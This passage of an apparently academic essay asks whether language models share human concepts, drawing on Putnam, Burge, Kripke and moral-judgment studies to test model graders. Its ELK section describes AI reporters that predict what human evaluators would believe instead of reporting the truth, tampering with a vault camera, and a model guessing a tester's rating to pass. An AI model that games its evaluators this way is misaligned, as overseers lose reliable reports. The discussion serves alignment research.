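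Putnam's other example involves only one planet. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech may draw the same conclusions from either word, for example that the thing is a tree and has leaves. But if she points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong. Putnam's explanation is that she defers to experts and uses "beech" for whatever they would call a beech.

Unlike "water" or "elm", "misleading" doesn't seem to name something with a hidden nature that scientists could discover. But a medical rubric might also contain "addictive" or "allergic reaction". A grader can use these terms much as her colleagues do and leave it to specialists to say exactly which cases they cover.

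### What relations leave open

A model trained only on text learns how words relate to other words, which may not settle what the words refer to. A diagram of four direction words can show why, with a double line between opposites and a single line between directions at right angles.

```
north ===== south
  |  \     /  |
  |     X     |
  |  /     \  |
east  =====  west
```

If "north" and "south" swap places, every line still joins the right kind of pair. Someone who knew only these relations couldn't tell which word was which. Adding that east comes next clockwise after north, south after east, and so on would rule out swapping "north" and "south" alone, but we could still swap them if we also swapped "east" and "west". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called what survives such swaps a structure description. *Symmetries and Paraparticles as a Motivation for Structuralism* (2010) explains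 that it gives the whole pattern of relations without specifying which object has which place in it.

English as a whole is much less symmetrical. To swap "north" and "south" everywhere, we would also have to swap "Arctic" with "Antarctic" and "polar bear" with "penguin", and eventually some fact wouldn't fit, such as that most people live north of the equator. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) reports that a model could infer what symbols meant from how they were arranged, even when their meanings could change with every passage, as if each were written in a new cipher. So the swapping problem probably matters less for a whole language than for a handful of words.

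The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a more general objection in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's theory of how we know the physical world. It works even when no two words can swap. Let R be a relation between words, such as being opposites. Take any collection with as many things as there are words, and pair each word a with one thing, f(a). Then define a new relation R′ between the things:

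R′(f(a), f(b)) exactly when R(a, b)

We can pair the words north, south, east and west with a mug, a pen, a phone and a lamp, in that order. If R′ relates objects whose words name opposite directions, it relates the mug to the pen and the phone to the lamp. These objects then have the same structure as the points of the compass. If all we know is that some things stand in some relations with this structure, we know only how many things there are.

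R′ does not seem to be a legitimate relation, because nothing about a mug makes it the opposite of a pen. But to exclude R′ we have to say which relations count, and that requires more than structure. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that a language model's relations can't be chosen freely in this way, because the measure of distance between its vectors is fixed and many of its relations are ones that people can recognise, such as one thing being a kind of another.

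This reply works best when researchers have measured the other side of the comparison independently. Nearly all of GPT-4's colours could be matched to people's without anyone inventing a relation between the colours to make them fit, so Newman's objection doesn't make that result trivial. But the researchers chose to compare GPT-4's ratings with people's ratings of colours, and people recognise which relations are interpretable. In both cases, part of the connection to the world comes from people who already know what the words refer to.

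### Adding reference to role

Block uses his second factor, reference, to reply to Putnam. "Water" has the same role for the women on the two planets, and so does the sentence "Water is more greenish than bluish", but the word refers to a different substance on each planet. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" have different roles but refer to the same substance.

This deals with the examples neatly, but a tester then has to check reference as well as role, and asking more questions won't necessarily help. Jerry Fodor complained that theories based on manipulating symbols inside a computer treat the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" like instructions for finding that sentence in a library book. Someone who followed the instructions would only find more words. In theory, Block's second factor and Harman's long-arm roles both supply the missing link to Napoleon, but the tester would still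 have to trace it.

Fodor and Lepore also asked what ties a sentence's inferential role to its truth conditions. Why couldn't a sentence have the role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number? Block answers that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question. That is a fair defence of his theory, but the tester still needs an answer. If any role could go with any reference, she could learn nothing about reference from a perfect match in roles.

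Toribio (1997) argues in *Twin Pleas* that a word's role and its reference can't be wholly independent, because much of what we do and say depends on our interaction with the world. This is surely right for everyday words. Someone who reasoned about "water" as we do, but used the word to refer to sand, would not get the water they needed. A match in roles is therefore fairly good evidence of a match in reference when a mistake about reference would have consequences for the person using the word. A model that only predicts text doesn't need water, so it would not face this consequence.

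When a person and a model both grade answers, they receive the same text, so a tester can check directly which answers each grader's label picks out. She couldn't do this if the label were "coconut" and the model had no camera. The check works well for "ungrammatical" but less well for "misleading", because whether an answer misleads depends on its readers, who aren't in the text.

### The patient who was wrong about arthritis

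A difference in inferences can be misleading too. In an example by the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man has had arthritis for years. He knows that it makes his joints stiff and hurts more in his fingers than in his ankles. One day he tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. She explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it in his thigh. He accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

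Before the appointment, the patient and the doctor would have disagreed about whether someone can have arthritis in the thigh. This sounds like a disagreement about a definition, so a tester comparing their inferences might conclude that they had different concepts. Burge thinks they had the same concept and the patient had a false belief about arthritis. If the patient had been thinking of another condition that can affect thighs, his fear might have been correct and the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

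Burge then imagines that the man had grown up with the same body and experiences, but in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for a complaint of the thigh. In that community his fear might well be true, because his word would refer to a wider group of conditions. Nothing inside him has changed, so what his word refers to must depend partly on the people around him, a view called social externalism.

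When the doctor corrects him, the patient takes her to be telling him something about the condition he was already worried about. He doesn't say that he meant something else by "arthritis". This counts against the sceptical objection that he had a private concept and exchanged it for the doctor's.

This suggests a further test for a model grader that never labels selective truths "misleading". The developer could tell it that true sentences can mislead, and see whether it changes both its label and the inferences that go with it. She should also give it some bad corrections, such as that only long answers can mislead, because accepting every correction would show only that the model is agreeable. The patient deferred to his doctor because she knew more about arthritis than he did, and he wouldn't have accepted the same correction from a plumber.

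### The octopus and the coconut

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have argued that a system trained on text alone can't learn what words mean. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and studies the messages until it can predict what each person will write. Then it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. The octopus has never been on land, so it couldn't pick out a coconut, however well it writes about them.

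Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume without showing that reference is the key to meaning. Many meaningful expressions refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine", or to nothing you could point at, such as "justice". Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on the stamps we have seen. We would recognise a stamp made of clear glass, or one the size of a house for posting very large packages, because we know how stamps relate to paying and to delivering letters. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference is one optional part of a conceptual role. Like colour, it matters for some concepts and not others. Bender and Koller's octopus therefore has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks other parts, such as what one looks like.

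They also explain how a model could recover roles from text. Text carries traces of how people used concepts to produce it, just as the moon's path carries traces of gravity. One of their examples is AlphaFold, a program trained to predict the shapes of proteins. It had never encountered a zinc ion, but it often correctly arranged the parts of a protein around the place where one belonged. The example also shows what may be missing, because AlphaFold left a gap of the right shape but it took a chemist to say that zinc goes there. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing what a text-trained model can recover as the structure of a codebook, including which entries are alike and how they combine.

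Piantadosi and Hill are right that reference isn't the whole of meaning, and they accept that it matters for some concepts, but their examples don't show that it is optional for "coconut". Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) go further in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They accept that models' internal states are systematically related, but argue that human conceptual roles also depend on bodily experience and social practice. They think models rely on the connection to the world that human authors have already made.

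### Inheriting what a word refers to

Perhaps a speaker can refer to something just by borrowing a word from other people, as people often do. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Luke, who knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a sentence saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so he has referred to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone.

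Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a language model may pick up words in the same way. It learns from text in which people used words to refer to things, and those words have that history even if the model can't detect it. Whether models' words refer depends on whether models belong to our linguistic community, which Mandelkern and Linzen consider plausible but leave open.

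Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that someone who picks up a word from other people refers to the same thing only if he intends to use it as they do. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that language models lack the intention to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any intention needed must be very slight, since most people couldn't describe having it, and that nobody has clearly shown that models can't have it.

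One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" by the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment, so nothing inside the model could determine which is meant. A language model does start with the same vector for both, but it then adjusts that vector to fit the surrounding words. Their doubts about intention don't depend on this argument, since a model that separates the two senses might still not intend anything by either.

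Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, tries to explain how an inherited link could make a difference inside a model. We can't inspect other people's private connections to things, so we judge that they are referring to Paris because they can tell Paris, France from Paris, Texas, accept corrections, and come back to the same city later in the conversation. Rhee argues that training turns the traces of such abilities in text into stable numerical relations, which give models a derivative kind of reference. A tester could then assess reference by checking these abilities. But Putnam's two women would both pass every check on "water", so passing doesn't guarantee that two speakers refer to the same thing.

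### Does it matter what the system is for?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks a chatbot can share our concepts but a pure text predictor can't, because their tasks differ. A medical chatbot has to diagnose people, so it will do badly unless it keeps track of their rashes and headaches. A text predictor only has to continue a text, which it can do by keeping track of which words usually follow which. Butlin therefore sees no reason to think it represents rashes themselves, and not just the word "rash".

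The chatbot has never seen a rash or had a headache, but Burge's patient could think about arthritis without knowing what it was. As Søgaard summarises the argument, Butlin considers three ways in which speakers come to share concepts, and a chatbot could use all three:

- It can defer to experts. If a user explains that a mark made by a pen isn't a tattoo, the chatbot should stop calling such marks tattoos.
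- It can take for granted that its own "tattoo" and other people's refer to the same thing, as people do when they learn a word.
- It can keep track of things through what people tell it. If it registers a headache whenever a user reports one, its internal symbol will vary with real headaches.

Developers now train most chatbots on human ratings as well as on text, so Butlin's denial applies to few of the systems that people talk to. But that training may not give a model the job we want it to have. By Butlin's reasoning, a grader trained to reproduce people's labels has the job of predicting labels. A developer who wants it to have the job of detecting misleading answers might do better to train it on what readers believed after reading the answers.

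Søgaard finds the distinction between chatbots and text predictors absurd. Suppose a developer trains a text predictor further as a chatbot, but the predictor already works so well as one that the training changes nothing. The chatbot and the original then have exactly the same parameters, yet only one is supposed to understand language. If people shared copies of both online, some copies would understand and others wouldn't, depending on which file they came from.

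This result is odd, but externalists already accept others like it. Putnam's two women are as alike as two people can be, yet they refer to different liquids because their histories differ. Origin matters for banknotes too, so a perfect forgery isn't money. But Søgaard's example shows that nobody could test for Butlin's distinction by examining the models, which is a problem for a developer who wants to know what her grader's words mean.

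### Translation without a dictionary

Søgaard's own argument starts from the fact that researchers have produced bilingual dictionaries without giving the computer a single translated word. They train one model on English text and another on German text. Each model arranges its words in a space, and the two arrangements have similar shapes. A program called the generator is then trained to move the English words into the German space, while a second program, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the moved words from real German ones. Training continues until the discriminator can no longer do so. If all goes well, "dog" will then be close to "Hund".

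Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax or inferential meaning, so they must have learned something more. He calls it weak reference, meaning a connection to some other representation of the world, such as another language, a set of images, or recordings of brain activity. He doesn't claim that the experiments show strong reference, which would be a connection to the world itself.

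The first step of the argument is doubtful. If English and German speakers reason about dogs in similar ways, "dog" and "Hund" will have similar inferential roles, and a program could match them by those roles alone. But a program given texts from Earth and Twin Earth would match "water" with "water" perfectly, even though the two words refer to different liquids. Finding "Hund" also gives us only another word, as in Fodor's complaint about the library.

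Experiments that match words with images are better evidence, because the images come from somewhere other than text. Søgaard reports that researchers have aligned language models with vision models using very little guidance about which word goes with which picture. He concludes that reference has more than one source. The structure inside a model may fix what its colour words refer to, while what a name like "Peano" refers to depends more on the chain of people who have used it.

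### Systems that see and act

The octopus can't find a coconut because it has access only to messages. A model with a camera can learn what coconuts look like, and a robot can fetch one, so Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to them as it stands. Butlin's distinction also applies differently to a robot that fetches things, because its job involves the things themselves. Piantadosi and Hill think that perceiving and acting in an environment like ours may give machines the richest and most human-like understanding of language.

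Floridi and colleagues disagree. They describe experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to connect words with matching scenes. A matching scene made the right word easier to predict, by more than the words that usually appear near it in text would explain, and disabling the parts of the network that carried the visual information made predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues still don't count this as a direct connection to the world. In their view, a photograph is a representation that people made with a device, and a robot processes sensor data without experiencing what it touches.

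The experiments seem to support a stronger conclusion than they justify. Light reaches our brains as signals from the retina, but nobody concludes that we see only signals. If the difference that matters is that people have conscious experience and robots don't, the objection is about experience, not about whether a word can refer to a coconut. Floridi and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether richer contact with the world could ever be enough.

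A camera doesn't guarantee that a word refers to the right thing, however. The image classifier that labelled pictures "wolf" was responding to the snow in them rather than the animal. Contact with the world gives a word something to refer to, but a tester still has to find out what, which she can do by showing the classifier a wolf on grass.

### Pain

From "She is in pain", we can infer that she wants it to stop, that she may be injured, and that a painkiller might help. A language model could match a person on all of these inferences. But a person usually says "I'm in pain" because she feels something, not because she inferred it from other sentences. On a view like Sellars's, responses of this kind belong to a word's role, so a model could match every verbal inference and still lack part of that role.

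It doesn't follow that the model lacks the concept. Fodor objected that conceptual role semantics can't explain how he and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, could mean the same thing by "Water tastes great". Block answers that her concept and Fodor's refer to the same stuff, however their roles differ. Similarly, some people are born unable to feel pain, but if one of them tells a doctor that her son is in pain, she is talking about pain, and the doctor will understand her.

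Some philosophers would say that someone who has never felt pain has only a second-hand concept of it, and lacks a "phenomenal" concept that nobody can have without having felt pain. Derek Ball has argued that there are no phenomenal concepts, because if social externalism is true, people can acquire the concept a word expresses by learning the word from others. Even if Ball is wrong, the second-hand concept seems good enough for advising a patient, and a language model might have it.

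The missing feeling matters much more when a model outputs "I am in pain" about itself. If words can inherit their reference as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest, the sentence may mean the same thing as when a person says it. That would be no reason to believe it, since Luke's message about Peano was meaningful and still false. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the sentence has no meaning, so it doesn't report anything.

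When people say they are in pain, we usually believe them, because pain tends to make people say so. A model has learned from a huge number of such sentences, and it could produce another because it fits the context, whether or not the model feels anything. Matching people's use of "pain" more closely will make its reports sound more convincing without making them better evidence that it feels something.

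Examining the model's internal activity may help a little. Rhee cites findings that some directions in this activity are related to emotions and affect what models do. Rhee takes this as evidence that traces of how people talk about feelings can become active inside a model, but not that the model refers to feelings as people do. If a tester found that "I am in pain" depended on such a direction, she would want to know whether it was just as active when the model wrote about a character with toothache.

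A model's reports about what it means by a word are also hard to rely on, although people's reports have a similar problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* notes that externalism makes it harder to explain how we know the contents of our own thoughts. The woman on Earth can't discover by reflection that she is thinking about H₂O and not XYZ. Likewise, we can't determine what a grader's label refers to from its account of what it means by "misleading".

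Some self-reports are easier to check. Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which models estimated how likely they were to answer a question correctly, and a tester can compare those estimates with the answers. When a person reports pain, a doctor can at least look for an injury and see whether a painkiller helps. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent checks would be for a language model.

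## Does agreement on tested cases carry over to new ones?

A tester can compare two graders on only some of the answers they will label. If they agree on the first thousand, she hopes they will agree on the next thousand. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke each invented a concept that shows how graders could agree on every tested answer and still disagree on later ones.

Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first claim implies that emeralds dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need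 a date to define "green", so mentioning a date doesn't by itself make the definition of "grue" a cheat.

Kripke's example is a kind of arithmetic:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Every sum you have done fits both "plus" and "quus", a function that gives the same answers as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone then asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what shows that you meant plus all along and not quus, which would make 5 the right answer. You could reply that you were following a rule about counting, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. You could reply that you were disposed to say 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes with long sums.

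Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact settles what you meant. A tester has a smaller problem. Any finite record of use fits many concepts that differ on later cases. She could reasonably ignore quus, Kripke's invented rival to addition, since nobody adds that way. But graders have a much less contrived rival concept.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 answers that people have labelled "misleading" or "not misleading". The model might learn to pick out answers that are misleading, or answers that these graders would rate misleading. If the graders made no mistakes, both rules give the same label to all 10,000. The rules give different labels to misleading answers that would fool the graders. For example, the maker of the sleeping pill might have run a second trial, in which far more people fell, and never published it. A chatbot that has seen those results might describe only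 the first trial, accurately and in full. Graders who check the answer against the published report would rate it "not misleading", but it would still leave the woman with a false belief about her father's risk.

### Reporting the facts or predicting the graders

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same split in an AI system that guards a diamond by controlling the machinery in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense account for the tampering.

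So the developers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues consider two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator has to convert this into "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
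- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so training gives no reason to prefer the translator. If people make even a few mistakes in the training answers, training favours the simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

A reporter's answers can depend heavily on the predictor's internal state without reporting any of the information in it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible. Rewarding reporters whose answers change more when the state changes would therefore count against a simulator, which ignores most of the state, but would not guarantee a translator.

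Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem into a theorem. They count an answer as honest if it is the one the system itself considers most probable, given what it observes. The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. They prove two things:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible in training simulates the evaluator.
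- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that it has no preference among systems that do equally well.

One example is a model that checks computer code. An engineer labels snippets correctly, and the model learns either to detect faulty code or to predict the engineer's labels. The difference appears only when a snippet contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

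The second result is that training *may* produce a simulator, with no estimate of how likely that is. It also doesn't rule out training that favors one outcome over the other, such as training that examines the system's internal workings. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so the system already has every concept the developers ask about. This should worry a tester, because even then, correct feedback doesn't guarantee that the system will use the right concept to answer. A model grader could therefore have the concept *misleading* and still output the label "misleading" to mean "these people would rate this misleading".

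Some evidence suggests that models' internal activity contains information their outputs don't reflect. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work in which simple probes of this activity recovered correct answers when the model's output was wrong. But a researcher who chooses a probe using labelled examples faces the same ambiguity, because the probe may have found what people believe instead of what is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under a range of evaluators, from weak to strong, and telling it which kind it faces. The developer then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. That seems sensible, but no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate from the evaluators it was trained with, much as we extrapolate from the emeralds we have examined to those we haven't.

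### The prisoners and the beard

Researchers have tested whether models still agree with people after small changes to moral scenarios. In 2023, Danica Dillion and others found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that models were responding to familiar wording. They rewrote 30 of the scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. In one pair, which differs by a single letter, a person cuts off an elder's beard either to shame him or to shave him.

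The researchers randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models each rated both sets ten times. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
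|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People rated shaming the elder −2.94 on average and shaving him 0.48. GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.90 and −3.82. When a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while the model's went from 3.86 to 3.81.

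People's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated at 0.54 with other people's ratings of the originals. A program that repeated the human ratings of the originals would therefore have scored 0.54 on the reworded set, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini and slightly less than Llama and Centaur. Llama's own ratings of the two sets correlated at 0.80 and Centaur's at 0.83, but these correlations were not significantly different from people's 0.54 after correction for multiple tests. However, a separate comparison found that the rewording changed both models' ratings differently from people's.

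The correlations of 0.99 on the original scenarios are also weaker evidence than they look. Every original scenario described a plainly good or plainly bad deed, and people's average scores were between 2.4 and 3.4 for the good deeds and between −3.5 and −2.0 for the bad ones. A rule that gave every good deed one score and every bad deed another would also have correlated with those averages at 0.99. The original scenarios can therefore show that the models and people agreed about which deeds were good, but very little else.

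Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that many of the reworded scenarios make little sense. In one, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. It is hard to say how these should be rated. But Schröder and colleagues had warned both the people and the models to expect strange scenarios, and the scenarios about the prisoners and the beard are not strange.

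Dillion and colleagues also ran their own test, using 72 of the older scenarios and 72 new versions that varied details such as how much harm someone did and whether they meant to. They collected ratings from 727 people and four models, including GPT-5. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.98 on the older scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. The models agreed with people more on scenarios that people found clear.

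Most of the improvement in the second study must come from its scenarios rather than from newer models, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini took part in both studies and did far better in the second. The new versions in the second study changed the wording along with the meaning, so a model that relied on wording could do well on them and still fail on the prisoner scenario, where a single word changes the meaning. Current models may well handle that scenario correctly, but a tester should check this with pairs that differ by only one word.

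Whether a model saw an experiment in training doesn't fully explain whether it matches people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tested models on classic experiments, and gave four models paraphrased and anonymised versions of two of them. In one experiment, a model reproduced people's behaviour without recognising the study. In the other, a game about trusting a stranger with money, two models usually recognised the study but didn't behave as people had.

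Models can also make the opposite mistake, changing their verdict when the meaning stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this on 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote the stories and four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged them. Changing a trivial detail or adding or removing a sentence altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is about how often the models changed their verdicts on identical text. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 per cent. The prompt format mattered even more. Different structured prompts, such as one requiring the explanation before the verdict, produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time.

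The study did not test people on the retellings, and they might also judge a quarrel differently when an outsider describes it. It would be harder to defend a person whose verdict depended on whether she gave it before or after writing her explanation.

### Why agreement might carry over

People do learn "green" and "plus" from a finite number of examples, so something must favour those concepts over "grue" and "quus". The philosopher David Lewis proposed that some properties are in themselves more natural than others, meaning that things which share them are really alike. On his view, a word refers to the most natural property that fits people's use of it well enough. Green things resemble one another in colour, whereas a green emerald from 2029 and a blue one from 2031 don't, though both are grue. If Lewis is right, two users who agree on many tested cases have probably settled on the same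 natural property, and should agree on most other cases too.

Appealing to naturalness deals well with quus but not with the graders. How people rate answers is a real pattern in the world, and it produced the labels. "Contains a false statement" may even be more natural than "misleading", since whether an answer misleads depends on its readers. A preference for natural concepts could therefore lead a model to the ones the developer is trying to avoid.

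In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell try to explain mathematically why different minds would arrive at matching concepts. They start from how quickly children learn words. A picture made of a million black or white dots can take 2^1,000,000 forms, and a concept could include or exclude each one. Picking one concept out of all the possible ones would take 2^1,000,000 yes-or-no answers, yet a child often learns a word from one or two examples. She must already have a short list of candidate meanings when she hears the word. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these are clusters of similar things she has noticed by herself.

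They then ask when two people, Alice and Bob, would find the same clusters. Suppose they are sorting flowers by their measurements. Their clusters will match, at least approximately, if three conditions hold:

- Alice and Bob expect the same range of measurements from new flowers.
- Within a cluster, knowing one of a flower's measurements tells them nothing more about the others.
- They can tell which cluster a flower belongs to even if they ignore any one measurement.

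For example, a standard clustering program grouped about 150 irises twice, from different starting points. The uncertainty about a flower's cluster in one run was 1.57 bits. Knowing its cluster in the other run reduced this to 0.22 bits, so each run's clusters nearly determined the other's.

The first condition requires Alice and Bob to agree already about what new cases will be like, which is much of what the tester wants to find out. Wentworth and Lorell don't yet know how to handle approximate agreement here, and they acknowledge also assuming that Alice and Bob measure the same features. Children might also share a list of candidates because they have similar brains, in which case a model might have a different list.

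"Misleading" doesn't seem to meet the third condition either. Several measurements of an iris point to the same species, but the misleading answer about the sleeping pill differs from a good one only in not mentioning the falls.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also predicts that agreement will depend on the kind of concept. The features people use to decide what counts as a dog are probably the best ones for predicting it, so a more capable system has little reason to move away from them. Our concepts in fundamental physics have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and a very capable system might replace them again. Other concepts, like "pawn" in chess, exist only because people wanted them for some purpose, and a system without that purpose might never form them. Words in a rubric are like "pawn" in this way, although a model that learns from human text has at least read a lot about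 the purpose.

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, suggesting that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. If they are right, we might hope that people and models have converged on much the same picture.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence was an artefact of size, because larger models get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. When the researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores for shuffled items, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Agreement remained about which few pictures or sentences are most like a given one (its neighbours), but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

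*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. One kind compares which items are neighbours, and the other compares distances. If the finding holds, it gives some reason to expect graders to agree on a new answer that closely resembles one they have already agreed on, but much less reason to expect agreement on an answer unlike any they have seen. These results also compare models with one another rather than with people, and the studies of similarity judgments found that a more capable model isn't always more like people.

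### When people have to decide

The new cases so far have had a right answer that a model might miss, but in other cases people haven't yet settled what their own concept covers. Suppose a chatbot can predict from long experience with a man that he will stop reading after two sentences. It gives him a complete and accurate answer about a pill, but puts the risk of falls in the third sentence. People didn't need to decide whether such an answer is misleading when everyone got the same leaflet.

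The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argues that much of what philosophers do is extend concepts to new cases. They compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles and revise both until they fit together. An AI system will have to do something similar whenever it encounters a situation unlike those in its training. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, especially ethical ones. We may still care that a system extends them the way we would, even though we couldn't say exactly what that way is, so he writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy.

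He doesn't think every difference matters. People get by without agreeing on whether a hot dog is a sandwich. A system with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he names "schmonesty", could be honest enough in all the cases that count. Many of the most dangerous things a system could do, such as killing people, can be classified as wrong without subtle philosophy. A system that is unsure about a hard case can also often ask.

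His main exception is manipulation. A very capable system will have ways of influencing people that nobody has thought about, some of which people can't understand. It would have to extend the concept of manipulation to these in a way we would endorse, and asking us would help less because its influence might affect our answer. The concept of "misleading" raises the same problem to a lesser degree.

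Carlsmith expects advanced systems to be able to work out how people would extend a concept, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to extend it that way themselves. This is close to the difference between predicting graders and sharing their concept, but here predicting people is harder to fault. If an extension is correct only because people would accept it after careful thought, then a model that predicts that judgment has found the right answer. The human simulator goes wrong because it predicts what people would say when they are missing a fact. A tester should therefore compare models with people who know the relevant facts and have had time to argue about the case.

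Even then, people may disagree. Carlsmith notes that two philosophers who extend a concept differently may have started with different concepts or may extend the same one in different ways, and that it isn't always clear which. If people split evenly on the man who stops after two sentences, the tester has no reason to fail a model for choosing either side.

### Choosing the cases

A large random sample doesn't solve these problems. If two graders agree on all of 300 answers drawn at random from a pool, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 1 per cent of the answers in the pool (the rule is 3/n). But this limit doesn't apply to kinds of answers missing from the pool, just as sums of numbers below 57 don't show whether someone means plus or quus. Rare kinds in the pool are also easy to miss. If 1 answer in 1,000 is a selective truth, a random sample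 of 300 will contain none about 74 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

She would do better to choose cases where concepts that fit the earlier record give different labels. For "misleading", they might include these:

| What changes | Example | What to expect if the grader shares the concept |
|---|---|---|
| The wording only | The same three true sentences, paraphrased | The label stays the same |
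| A word or two, and the meaning | "No participant under 60 had a serious fall" becomes "under 90", for a trial where that is true | The label changes to "not misleading" |
| What people can check | The model knows about the unpublished trial, but ordinary graders don't | The label is "misleading", although those graders would disagree |
| How clear the case is | The answer mentions the falls, but only in a footnote | The model is unsure where people are divided |
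| The kind of situation | The chatbot puts the falls where one particular man won't read them | The label is one that informed people would accept after discussion |

Neither of the first two rows is a sufficient test on its own. A grader that never changes its label passes the first and fails the second, as GPT-4o-mini did with the prisoners. A grader that changes its label whenever the text changes might do the reverse.

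The third row comes closest to separating the two rules the model might have learned from the 10,000 answers. The tester has to know about the second trial herself, so she can build such cases only where somebody knows the truth. Passing isn't conclusive either, because a model might guess that the tester has seen the unpublished results and predict her rating instead of the ordinary graders'. She could make this less likely by mixing these cases in with routine work.

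For all five rows, people have to label the same new cases. Researchers rarely do this. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of 53 studies that used language models to simulate people found only one that had compared the models' predictions with people's on novel scenarios. The tester should also ask people how clear each case is, so that disagreement about an unclear case, such as an elderly mosquito, counts less than disagreement about a clear one, such as a prisoner.

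## Does a language model draw inferences of its own, in the sense the theory needs?

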